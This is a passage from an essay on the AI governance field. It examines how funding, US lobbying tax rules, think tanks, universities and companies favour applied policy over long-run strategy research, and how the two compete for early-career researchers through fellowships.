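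An agreement like this lets applied researchers start before strategists have finished, but it can break down without warning because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Two people might both support compulsory reports on large training runs, one because she expects dangerous AI by 2028 and the other because he wants good records by 2045. If 2028 passes without dangerous AI, she may decide that the reports are pointless just as they become useful to him. Stix and Maas also warn that an early agreement on one policy can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. A review date in the law would at least give both sides an occasion to resume that discussion.

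## What funders, think tanks, universities and companies reward

A field can support a mixture of projects only if someone pays for each of them. Funders and employers in AI governance want different results by different dates. Some of their demands appear in calls for proposals, annual reports and tax rules. Accounts of the others are guesses about people's motives, several of them Green-Lowe's.

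### Funders

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few sources. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the funders the digest lists. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The digest's figures cover technical research as well as governance, and many are guesses based on public information.

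In the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, funding is less concentrated, with about $1 billion of the roughly $1.8 billion total coming from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Researchers who took the foundation's money would depend less on Tuna and Moskovitz, but more on the fortunes of a company that many of them study.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, sought both applied and strategy research in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. Five of the call's six subject areas were mostly applied: technical tools for governance, detailed government policies, safety practices for companies, international agreements, and law. The sixth, strategic analysis, included research on timelines and on how AI might cause a catastrophe. The call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic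 risks, so a study of bias in hiring software would probably have failed, while a study of how fast AI might improve itself could have succeeded.

Coefficient's criteria were a little easier for applied researchers to meet. It first considered whether a project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, then the applicant's track record and judgement. It also suggested asking whether any likely result would have concrete implications for strategy, company policy or government policy. Strategists can show this too, but it is easier for someone studying a pending rule, because they can already name the decision their work would inform.

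The length of the grants matters more. Coefficient usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once it had more evidence of success. After two years, an applied researcher may be able to show that a regulator used their test procedure, while a strategist whose idea will take ten years to influence a decision can show only papers and the opinions of colleagues.

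Coefficient closed the call partly to give its staff more time to look for critical gaps, though it expected to open other calls later. The staff's view of what is missing now counts for more. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, argues that funders who start from their own view of what should exist miss projects that nobody thought to ask for. Its Transformative AI Fund, announced in 2026, takes applications from anyone. The fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects most of them to achieve little or nothing.

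That makes it a better fit than Coefficient for one person with an odd strategic idea. But the fund started with only about $1 million, and it expects to give only a small minority of its grants to work on flourishing futures and digital sentience. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000.

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe suggests that the field invests too little in advocacy partly because academic researchers make up most of the staff at the major funders. When he began the series in 2025, most institutional donors had turned down his group, and it had 30 days of money left. The group had closed by that October.

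Funders may have doubted that particular group. Eevee (2025), in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, quotes another writer's report that Open Philanthropy made large grants to both the charitable and the lobbying sides of Americans for Responsible Innovation. If so, the largest funder was willing to pay for lobbying, and the academic background of its staff can't be the whole explanation.

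### How American tax law treats research and lobbying

American donors also have a legal reason to prefer research. A 501(c)(3) charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying makes up a substantial part of its activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, which includes contacting legislators about a bill, urging the public to contact them, and advocating for or against its passage.

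"Substantial" is vague, so most charities can choose a numerical test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale in which the share of spending allowed for lobbying falls as the charity grows.

| Charity's annual spending | Permitted lobbying | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
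| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years may lose its tax exemption. Because the scale favours small groups, ten independent charities that each spend $1.5 million could together spend $2.25 million on lobbying, while a single charity that spends $15 million could use only $900,000.

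Private foundations face a stricter rule and must pay tax on every dollar they spend on lobbying. The exceptions mostly protect research. In an IRS example, a foundation's report on pesticides may conclude that legislators should act promptly, as long as it sets out the facts on both sides fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. A one-sided report in favour of a pending ban does not qualify. By the same reasoning, a foundation could publish a balanced study of chip tracking that recommends a law. But if it published a series of studies and timed part of the series to influence the vote on a specific bill, it would owe tax on that part.

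Another exception covers discussion of broad social and economic problems. This gives strategy research a small legal advantage over applied research, because a paper on whether superintelligence is dangerous falls well outside the rule, while a memo on section 4 of a bill may not. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a foundation can also give a legislature technical advice, but only if the legislature expressly asks for it, so a foundation's engineer who spots a loophole can't rely on this exception until a committee requests advice.

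These rules still let a foundation give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying (Code of Federal Regulations, *Propaganda influencing legislation*, 2012). A foundation may also fund the part of a project that isn't lobbying. If a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give $180,000 without owing tax. In another example, a university uses part of a research grant to send someone to testify in Congress on a specific bill, and the foundation owes no tax.

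Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy* explains that the definition of lobbying also excludes advocacy on regulations and executive orders, so charities may do as much of it as they like. A charity could campaign without limit for an order like Biden's, but would have to count its spending on a campaign for the same rule in a statute as lobbying. This pushes charities towards policies that a new president can revoke on the first day in office.

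Nobody has shown how much of the field's preference for research comes from these rules. Many American charities do no lobbying, according to the full title of The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying*, so caution or habit may matter more than the legal limits. A group's legal category is also a poor guide to the work it does. A reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out that several 501(c)(3) charities, including MIRI and PauseAI US, do advocacy. The post's author agreed that the type of work mattered more than tax status, but kept the distinction because it affects which other donors can support a group.

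### Think tanks

A think tank has to satisfy both its donors and the officials it hopes to influence. Donors pay the salaries and usually want evidence that the work reached someone with power, such as a private briefing or a place on a drafting committee. This favours applied research, especially if officials can use it while they are interested in the issue.

Officials' interest comes in bursts. In May 2026, for example, the White House briefly considered approving AI models before their release. A think tank could have used that opportunity if it had a finished proposal, but not if it was halfway through a three-year study. Green-Lowe thinks the news and the strength of a coalition usually affect whether a policy passes more than its exact quality does. If he is right, think tanks have good reason to keep several adequate proposals ready rather than spend years improving one.

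Policy organisations also have reason to look respectable to both parties. According to Green-Lowe, some that seem to focus on catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests. He considers this a mistake, because politicians who believe it have no special reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have no reason to trust the group. But these organisations do risk political attack, as RAND found when Senator Cruz demanded details of its part in Biden's executive order on AI. We can only guess how often researchers drop a subject because it sounds strange.

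GovAI, an applied group, uses its annual reports to tell supporters about work such as its threshold forecasts and its contributions to the EU's code of practice, which officials can use without sharing GovAI's views about the far future. The reports also present the centre's rapid growth as an achievement. Growth helps a think tank keep experts on hand for Washington and Brussels at the same time, but it also means more salaries to cover whenever a grant ends.

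### Forethought, a group built for long-run questions

Forethought made nearly the opposite choices. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group in mid-2024, using what was left of the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research to start its operations. They modeled it partly on FHI. Its research topics include how to avoid dictatorship after very rapid AI progress, what rights to give digital beings and how to allocate resources in space.

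The founders planned to "stay small" and grow slowly, hiring from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about AI's future. They would write mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and would not work directly with policymakers. Senior researchers could follow their own instincts about what to study. The founders also said they focused more than many existing organisations on ideas outside the "Overton window", the range of views currently acceptable in public. This is some evidence that other employers discourage such ideas, though the founders are an interested party.

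This design removes most of the pressures that a think tank faces. A researcher at Forethought doesn't need a senator's approval or a topic that is in the news. But other people have to bring the work to decision-makers, and it can get lost at each handover. Success depends largely on the judgement of a few expert readers, who may share the group's assumptions.

Forethought also depended heavily on two wealthy donors, who by its launch had given it enough to continue at its existing size until about March 2026. The founders wanted another $1–2 million to find more donors, hire more researchers and extend their reserves to two years. Even $2 million is about a sixth of what GovAI spent in 2025. Forethought was still operating in 2026, when it published MacAskill and Taylor's note on timelines.

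Research on long-run questions may take ten years to influence anyone, so a group with two years of funding has to persuade donors to renew it well before then, even if the group was designed for long-run work. But it has to persuade only a few donors, and one who already cares about the distant future may accept a good paper as sufficient progress. GovAI can point to a code of practice, which more kinds of donor would recognise as an achievement.

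### Universities

Universities give a few researchers more time than other institutions do. A professor with a permanent post can work on one question for decades without showing a donor any influence on policy, which ought to suit strategy research. But academics usually have to earn such a post by publishing in the journals of a single discipline, where reviewers look for a recognised method and a contribution to an existing debate. These are general features of academic careers, and their effect on AI governance research is partly inferred.

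Universities probably favour work in the middle of Clarke's spectrum, such as a lawyer's article on liability for AI accidents or an economist's model of a race between two companies. The disentanglement research that Flynn wanted is harder to publish because it has no settled method and often crosses several disciplines. Drafting a clause for a committee earns even less academic credit, since a hiring panel in political science has little reason to count it. A researcher might therefore find both the most speculative and the most practical work bad for their career.

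Doctoral students also need a supervisor who is willing to take on the topic and able to judge it. A student who wants to study the control of superintelligence may find only a philosopher who knows nothing about chips, or an engineer who considers the question unscientific. A thesis also takes years, and a student who began one in 2023 on the reporting rule in Biden's order would have seen the rule revoked before finishing.

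Interdisciplinary institutes are supposed to solve these problems by employing people whom no single department would hire. But an institute may still need a department's permission to recruit. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring even though it had a large grant and applicants. Long-run researchers at a university need a secure place in its administrative structure as well as a generous donor.

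### Companies

AI companies pay researchers from investment and sales, and a finding that delays a product can cost them a lot. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that such incentives shape what companies publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories by title and abstract.

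The "governance research" in the study's title is largely technical safety work, such as alignment and model testing. The study also included papers from its main database only if their title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "GPT", and a paper on chip export controls could easily contain none of these terms. The results therefore provide little evidence about how companies divide their effort between applied policy and long-run strategy, but they provide some about which safety questions companies study in public.

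Company research concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. To measure work on high-stakes uses after release, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They found such words in 4 per cent of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of university papers (217 of 3,578), after dividing the credit for joint papers. The totals include all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety.

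The universities had no chatbot to protect and still published little on these subjects, so commercial pressure can't explain most of the neglect. The separate subjects are more informative, and dividing the study's counts by each group's output gives these rates:

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
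| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which makes commercial sense because customers notice false answers and broken code. They wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, and much of that harm falls on people who are not customers. The rates for persuasion are close, although a company might well prefer to avoid the subject. The persuasion figures come from only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, so they are weak evidence either way.

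The keyword search is also crude. The finance row would include a paper on forecasting share prices with a language model, and only 18 per cent of the finance papers counted as safety research. The search could also miss a medical paper that never mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance.

Strauss and colleagues blame two influences, commercial pressure and a philosophy of existential risk that directs attention to the model itself. Their counts can't separate the effects of the two. They also have a position to defend, since they work for the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies open their records to outside researchers.

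Their evidence is better on access to data. Companies hold detailed logs of how people use their products, while outsiders have only incident reports and old or heavily summarised chats. An outsider may therefore lack the data to even start measuring harm from a deployed chatbot, but anyone can read a bill or study the long-run effects of AI. Some independent researchers may choose strategy or legislation because they can study those subjects without company data.

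Published papers also don't include what companies learn and keep to themselves. The number of public papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

### Why few researchers draft bills

Many papers discussed Green-Lowe's orphaned policies, but hardly any legal text had been written for them. In online discussions, people in the field have suggested that researchers avoid drafting because it exposes them to error. A paper can recommend licensing for advanced AI and then list five considerations that might change the conclusion, but a bill has no room for such caveats. Drafting also raises questions that many researchers find dull, such as which department should receive a form.

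This is plausible, but it is conjecture about other people's motives, and it comes partly from people who favour concrete policy work. Some researchers do draft, including Bas and Green-Lowe's staff. Caution can also be sensible, because a bad bill can do more damage than a bad paper. One person who made the argument accepted this, but thought the field had gone too far in discouraging capable people from trying.

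The documented incentives for writing detailed policy proposals are mixed. Coefficient, the largest funder, asked in its call for government policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. Tax law is less favorable, because a charity that sends a legislator a model bill and asks for support is lobbying. Draft bills are also of little use to academic journals.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If researchers fear being wrong in public, they could publish joint drafts labelled as open to criticism. If the work bores them, a funder could hire legislative lawyers to do the drafting. If the tax rules are the obstacle, a committee's written request for advice would partly remove it. A funder could compare these remedies cheaply by offering each to researchers who have already published a general proposal and counting how many produce a usable text within six months.

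## How the two compete for early-career researchers

People who want to work on AI governance often take a short course, then a fellowship of about three months, and then look for a job. The courses are mostly the same for applied policy and strategy, and the two paths begin to separate at the fellowship stage. Applied policy has many more job openings.

### From a first course to a first job

Taking an introductory course doesn't commit students to either kind of work. AIS Collab is piloting one based on research by MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought. In the third week, students ask what a good future would be, and in the fourth, how to protect an AGI project from a coup. Later they work on a project of their own. They could finish the course wanting to write about the distant future or to draft rules for a government AI programme.

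Early-career researchers can find a next step more easily in policy than in strategy. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts dozens of programmes into a grid by the experience they expect and the work they lead to. It has columns for technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work such as operations, but none for strategy. Its author filled in the grid with an AI model's help and admits that the placements rest partly on intuition. Strategy courses may also be harder to run. In a post about how people enter the field, Roman reports hearing that the training organisation BlueDot struggled with one because it was hard to choose participants and define what they should produce.

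Most openings in strategy are inside larger programmes. MATS is a research fellowship best known for technical safety work, but its *Strategy and Forecasting* describes a track on AI timelines, competition between states and the future of institutions after AGI. In one part of the programme, fellows can work with Forethought on questions such as when to hand power to superhuman AI. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows there spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a topic of their own, so they can choose either applied policy or long-run strategy.

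Other fellowships are plainly applied. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects other than traditional research, including some proposed by partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also has an applied track. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, past fellows have run policy workshops, helped assess grant applications and worked on policy memos.

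The difference is largest when fellows look for permanent work. IAPS lists former fellows in government, industry and think tanks such as RAND. Strategists have far fewer places to apply. In a comment on Lizka's *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a Forethought staff member said its research team had six people.

### What the hiring data cover

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, collected every public document she could find on hiring and training in the field over a period of about three years. She identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work within the community worried about extreme risks. Her best guess was that the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. Some unpublished data pointed to a high need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both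 the technology and policy.

Zurek was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. She found "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations want from recruits, and the most comprehensive post on the subject was three years old. She had also been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot.

Her figures for technical research are firmer and much larger. She reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should graduate from technical fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Neither figure covers governance, though people sometimes quote them for AI safety as a whole.

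Even the guess for the number of governance graduates is large compared with the number of jobs. If about 500 people graduate each year, they roughly equal the 489 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted at non-technical organisations in 2025. GovAI, one of the larger employers, added six researchers that year. Many graduates must therefore go to governments, companies or universities, return to their previous jobs, or leave the field.

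### Clay's case against training so many researchers

Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the field's entry programmes choose and train too many researchers. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for work other than research, and none of those accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. A person slightly too weak at research for a fellowship might be excellent at government work or advocacy, but would find few ways in. People who had entered as researchers ended up managing organisations and meeting officials, which might not be what they did best.

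Clay had reason to feel strongly about this, because he had spent six months unsuccessfully applying to fellowships. He based the argument on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people who run organisations, most of whom agreed with him. One person who does a lot of hiring replied that the field already puts considerable effort into training people for policy, and that they would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities.

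Clay's argument bears only indirectly on the choice between applied policy and strategy, because he grouped all research together. He would count both an economist studying whistleblower rewards and a philosopher studying space governance as researchers. If he is right, the field is mainly short of advocates, managers and officials. The applied tracks at GovAI and IAPS would meet some of that need, but a new strategy fellowship would not.

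To see what became of fellows, Clay (2025), in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, went through the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. About 80 per cent seemed still to be working in AI safety. Just over a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. About 11 per cent had done one afterwards, which he thought inefficient. These are his figures for four programmes with a large governance component, and for MATS:

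| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |

(ERA trains young researchers in both technical and governance subjects, and Talos concentrates on placing people in European policy jobs.)

A second fellowship might mean that someone couldn't find a job or, as one commenter suggested, that some people need six months to change careers while others need three. Clay's data aren't enough to tell which, and the 12 people from IAPS are too few to draw conclusions from.

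The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence. Clay found people through what they had posted on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship in it. He used AI tools to extract the data and then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He also estimated that 4.5 per cent had joined leading AI companies but not their explicit safety teams, which some readers would regard as a loss. Zurek cites the figure with a warning and suspects that the true share is lower for short or remote programmes. Clay also didn't record whether people went on to work on applied policy or strategy, which is the largest gap for deciding how to divide effort between them.

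### Advice to start with concrete work

80,000 Hours recommends macrostrategy to people who suit it, but its April 2026 career profile describes several drawbacks. There are few posts, and employers are selective. Researchers need to enjoy abstract questions, because they often can't check their conclusions against reality. They also have to work largely on their own, since few people have explored these questions before them. 80,000 Hours advises against assuming that independent or academic work is a good substitute for a post, because it usually brings less feedback and fewer routes to influence.

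The profile suggests that people might try AI governance or technical safety research before applying for macrostrategy posts, because the questions are more concrete and the feedback is better. Someone who wants a quicker test can spend 10 or 20 hours on one strategic question and ask people in the field for their opinion of the result.

Muehlhauser gave similar advice for a different reason in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Since nobody knew which goals to pursue, he thought people should choose jobs largely for what they would learn about themselves and for the career capital they would build. They could earn credibility over many years in a government or company, and use it once the goals were clearer. He wanted them to be ready for an "AI crunch time", a period in which people make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if one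 came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

Some of that advice has held up better than the rest. In 2021 graduates could plan on several years of preparation, but by 2026 the period in which he expected the crunch to begin had already started. A junior post in a legislature's technology office may now be useful for influencing this year's decisions as well as for building career capital. Planning to spend ten years working up to a senior post is riskier than it was in 2021.

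Both pieces of advice send would-be strategists into applied work first. This does the field little harm if enough of them return to strategy, but if hardly any do, strategy will slowly run short of people. If 500 people a year finish governance fellowships and one in a hundred later moves to strategy, that is five new strategists a year, nearly as many as Forethought's whole research team when its staff gave that figure.

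### Are newcomers, posts or mentors scarce?

Willing newcomers do not appear to be scarce, so a person who chooses policy need not leave strategy short of people. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) reports 631 applications for a summer programme that took 31 people, or about one place for every 20 applications. Zurek found that most governance fellowships also received plenty of applications in 2026. These totals overstate the number of applicants because many people apply to several programmes, but a programme that loses one good applicant to a rival usually has others to consider.

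Suitable newcomers may be harder to find. Zurek learned that at least a few governance fellowships did not fill all their places, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Citizenship, location and qualifications also narrow the choice. Some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and most American policy work requires time in Washington.

Strategy posts are scarce. Forethought was designed to stay small, and most of the other employers that 80,000 Hours names do macrostrategy alongside other work. Flynn complained in 2017 that institutions were too small to absorb newcomers, and this is still true for strategy work.

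The shortage of mentors may be the tightest limit. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with many promising juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations with money to hire often couldn't use it, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people well. Employers therefore looked for recruits who needed almost no guidance, and gave great weight to recommendations from researchers they trusted. As MATS notes, most of the interviews were about technical work rather than governance. MATS also runs a training programme that depends on donations, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

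Strategy is probably worse off because it has so few experienced people. Six researchers mentoring two fellows each would train 12 a year.

The two kinds of work compete mainly for the small number of people who could succeed at either, and for the supervisors who could guide either. A GovAI researcher who takes on a fellow studying AI timelines has less time for one studying the EU's code of practice. A recruitment campaign would do little to ease this competition and would mostly add to the applicants waiting for a place. New strategy posts would help only if someone could supervise the people in them. A funder could do more by paying experienced researchers to mentor, or by hiring research managers, who, according to Zurek, don't have to be great researchers themselves.

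Fellowships could easily check this diagnosis by asking everyone who declines an offer what they chose instead. If most people who decline strategy places go into policy, the two fields are competing for the same recruits. Fellowships could also count the applicants whom a mentor wanted but had no time to supervise.

### Three claims about where to begin

People often say that applied work builds more transferable skills, and what employers want provides some evidence for this. The interviewees told MATS that governance candidates mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how a rule is made, and the interviewees thought people could learn much of this only on the job. By contrast, a researcher at Forethought warned applicants that people don't learn "well-scoped skills or knowledge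 by default" there, though he had learned a lot about how to do this kind of research.

But nobody has followed two similar groups of people, one in each kind of work, to see whose skills proved more useful. Skills also vary in how well they transfer within applied work, and someone who spends a year on one failed bill may learn little they can use elsewhere. AI may also change which skills matter. Organisations told MATS that within two to five years they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical tasks and more people with good judgement about what to work on, though they were talking mostly about technical research. If the same happens in policy, summarising bills will become less useful as training, and practice at choosing questions will become more useful.

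The second claim is that people who start in applied work rarely return to strategy. Roman worries that career choices are "sticky", so that people who commit to one type of job are much less likely to leave it, but offers no figures. This might be true because of a good salary, a growing reputation in one subject, or a lack of strategy posts to move to. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. But they came from outside the field, and someone who has worked on AI policy for five years would already have the knowledge and contacts that outsiders lack.

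Some people did move. One Forethought researcher spent a couple of years on AI governance research, independently and with various collaborators, before joining. IAPS lists the AI Futures Project, which writes long-range scenarios, among the places where its policy fellows have found jobs. Neither example shows how common such moves are, so the claim is still a guess. Someone could test it by taking Clay's list and recording which kind of work each person was doing one, three and five years after the fellowship.

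Some respected people support the third claim, that junior researchers can't do strategy well. Muehlhauser's advice to work first in a government or a leading AI company is consistent with it. But he also suggested that people without that experience answer a narrow question chosen by someone who has it.

Some strategy employers don't insist on seniority. Forethought's 2025 advertisement for a (Senior) Research Fellow asked for "either a strong research track record or a commitment to learning rapidly", and one of its researchers hoped to hear from clever, independent thinkers who had done little work on the subject. In older advice on AI strategy careers, BlueDot Impact estimated that fewer than half of the researchers had doctorates. This shows that juniors can get in, or at least that some employers would consider them, but not that their work is good, which is hard to establish for strategists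 of any age. The evidence does support the claim that most juniors need close supervision and that little is available in strategy.

### A graduate with two offers

Suppose a politics graduate has offers for early 2027 from the IAPS policy fellowship and the MATS strategy track. She can't take both, because the MATS winter programme runs from 19 January to 10 April and the IAPS fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May.

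Pay needn't decide an early-career researcher's choice between IAPS and MATS. IAPS would pay her $18,000, plus $3,000 if she worked from Washington or London. In summer 2026, MATS paid $15,000 and covered housing and meals, so the two offers are about equal if housing and meals would cost her $2,000 a month. MATS offers longer support afterwards. It expected about three-quarters of its summer fellows to continue for another 6 to 12 months, while more than half of IAPS's last cohort stayed for 4 to 12 more weeks.

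Aptitude matters most when an early-career researcher chooses between policy and strategy. Suppose a year of useful policy work is worth 1 unit and a year of good strategy work is worth 3. She would be useful from the start in policy but would produce nothing useful in her first year of strategy. After that year, she either gets a strategy post and does it well, or moves to policy with no further loss. If her chance of getting the post is *p* and the decisions she hopes to influence are *T* years away, policy yields *T* units and strategy yields (*T* − 1)(1 + 2*p*). The two yields are equal when *T* = 1 + 1/(2*p*).

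| Her chance of succeeding in strategy | Years she needs before strategy is the better start |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3.5 |
| 40% | 2.25 |

The values of 1 and 3 are invented, but the table shows why she should find out more about her chances before she decides. The 20-hour project that 80,000 Hours suggests would take her half a working week. If two experienced strategists find it dull, she has learned something useful in little time.

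Citizenship can change the value of the policy route. IAPS requires fellows on its Washington track to already have the right to work in the United States. A graduate without that right could attend the opening fortnight there, if she got a visa, and do the rest remotely, but she would miss the office contacts that Washington fellows say they value highly. Some government jobs would also be closed to her later. If a year of American policy work is worth only half a unit to her, a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in strategy is enough to favour strategy with three years to go instead of six. MATS accepts people of every nationality, and about half of its fellows are international. A French graduate might do better still by looking for applied work in Brussels, where her passport is an advantage.

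An early-career researcher's mentor could matter more than the name of the programme. Fellows in one MATS strategy stream study how Congress can oversee a government that uses powerful AI, and they sometimes deal directly with policymakers, so she could learn a good deal about applied policy there. At MATS she would apply to particular streams, while IAPS selects its fellows first and then matches them with mentors, who have the final say. She should ask how often she would meet her mentor and whether employers she might want to work for trust the mentor's recommendations. If a better mentor raised her chance of succeeding in strategy from 10 to 20 per cent, the number of years she needs would fall from six to three and a half.

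Timelines affect the choice less than she might expect. If her chance is 20 per cent and the important decisions are three years away, strategy yields 2.8 units and policy 3. If they are ten years away, strategy yields 12.6 and policy 10. Choosing strategy therefore loses her 0.2 units on the short timeline and gains her 2.6 on the long one. If the two timelines are equally likely, strategy stays ahead even if she gives the short one three times the weight because work has more leverage there. If her chance is 10 per cent, the same weighting favours policy.

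She could also follow the advice of 80,000 Hours and do policy for a year before she tries strategy. With ten years to go, suppose that the experience raises her chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent. The first year yields 1 unit, the second yields nothing, and the other eight yield 1.6 each, which makes 13.8. This is more than the 12.6 from starting in strategy, but if she never leaves policy, she ends up with 10. The year in policy is worthwhile if she is at least 68 per cent likely to leave a job that may be going well. For now, she can estimate this chance only from her own habits and from talking to people who once had the same plan.
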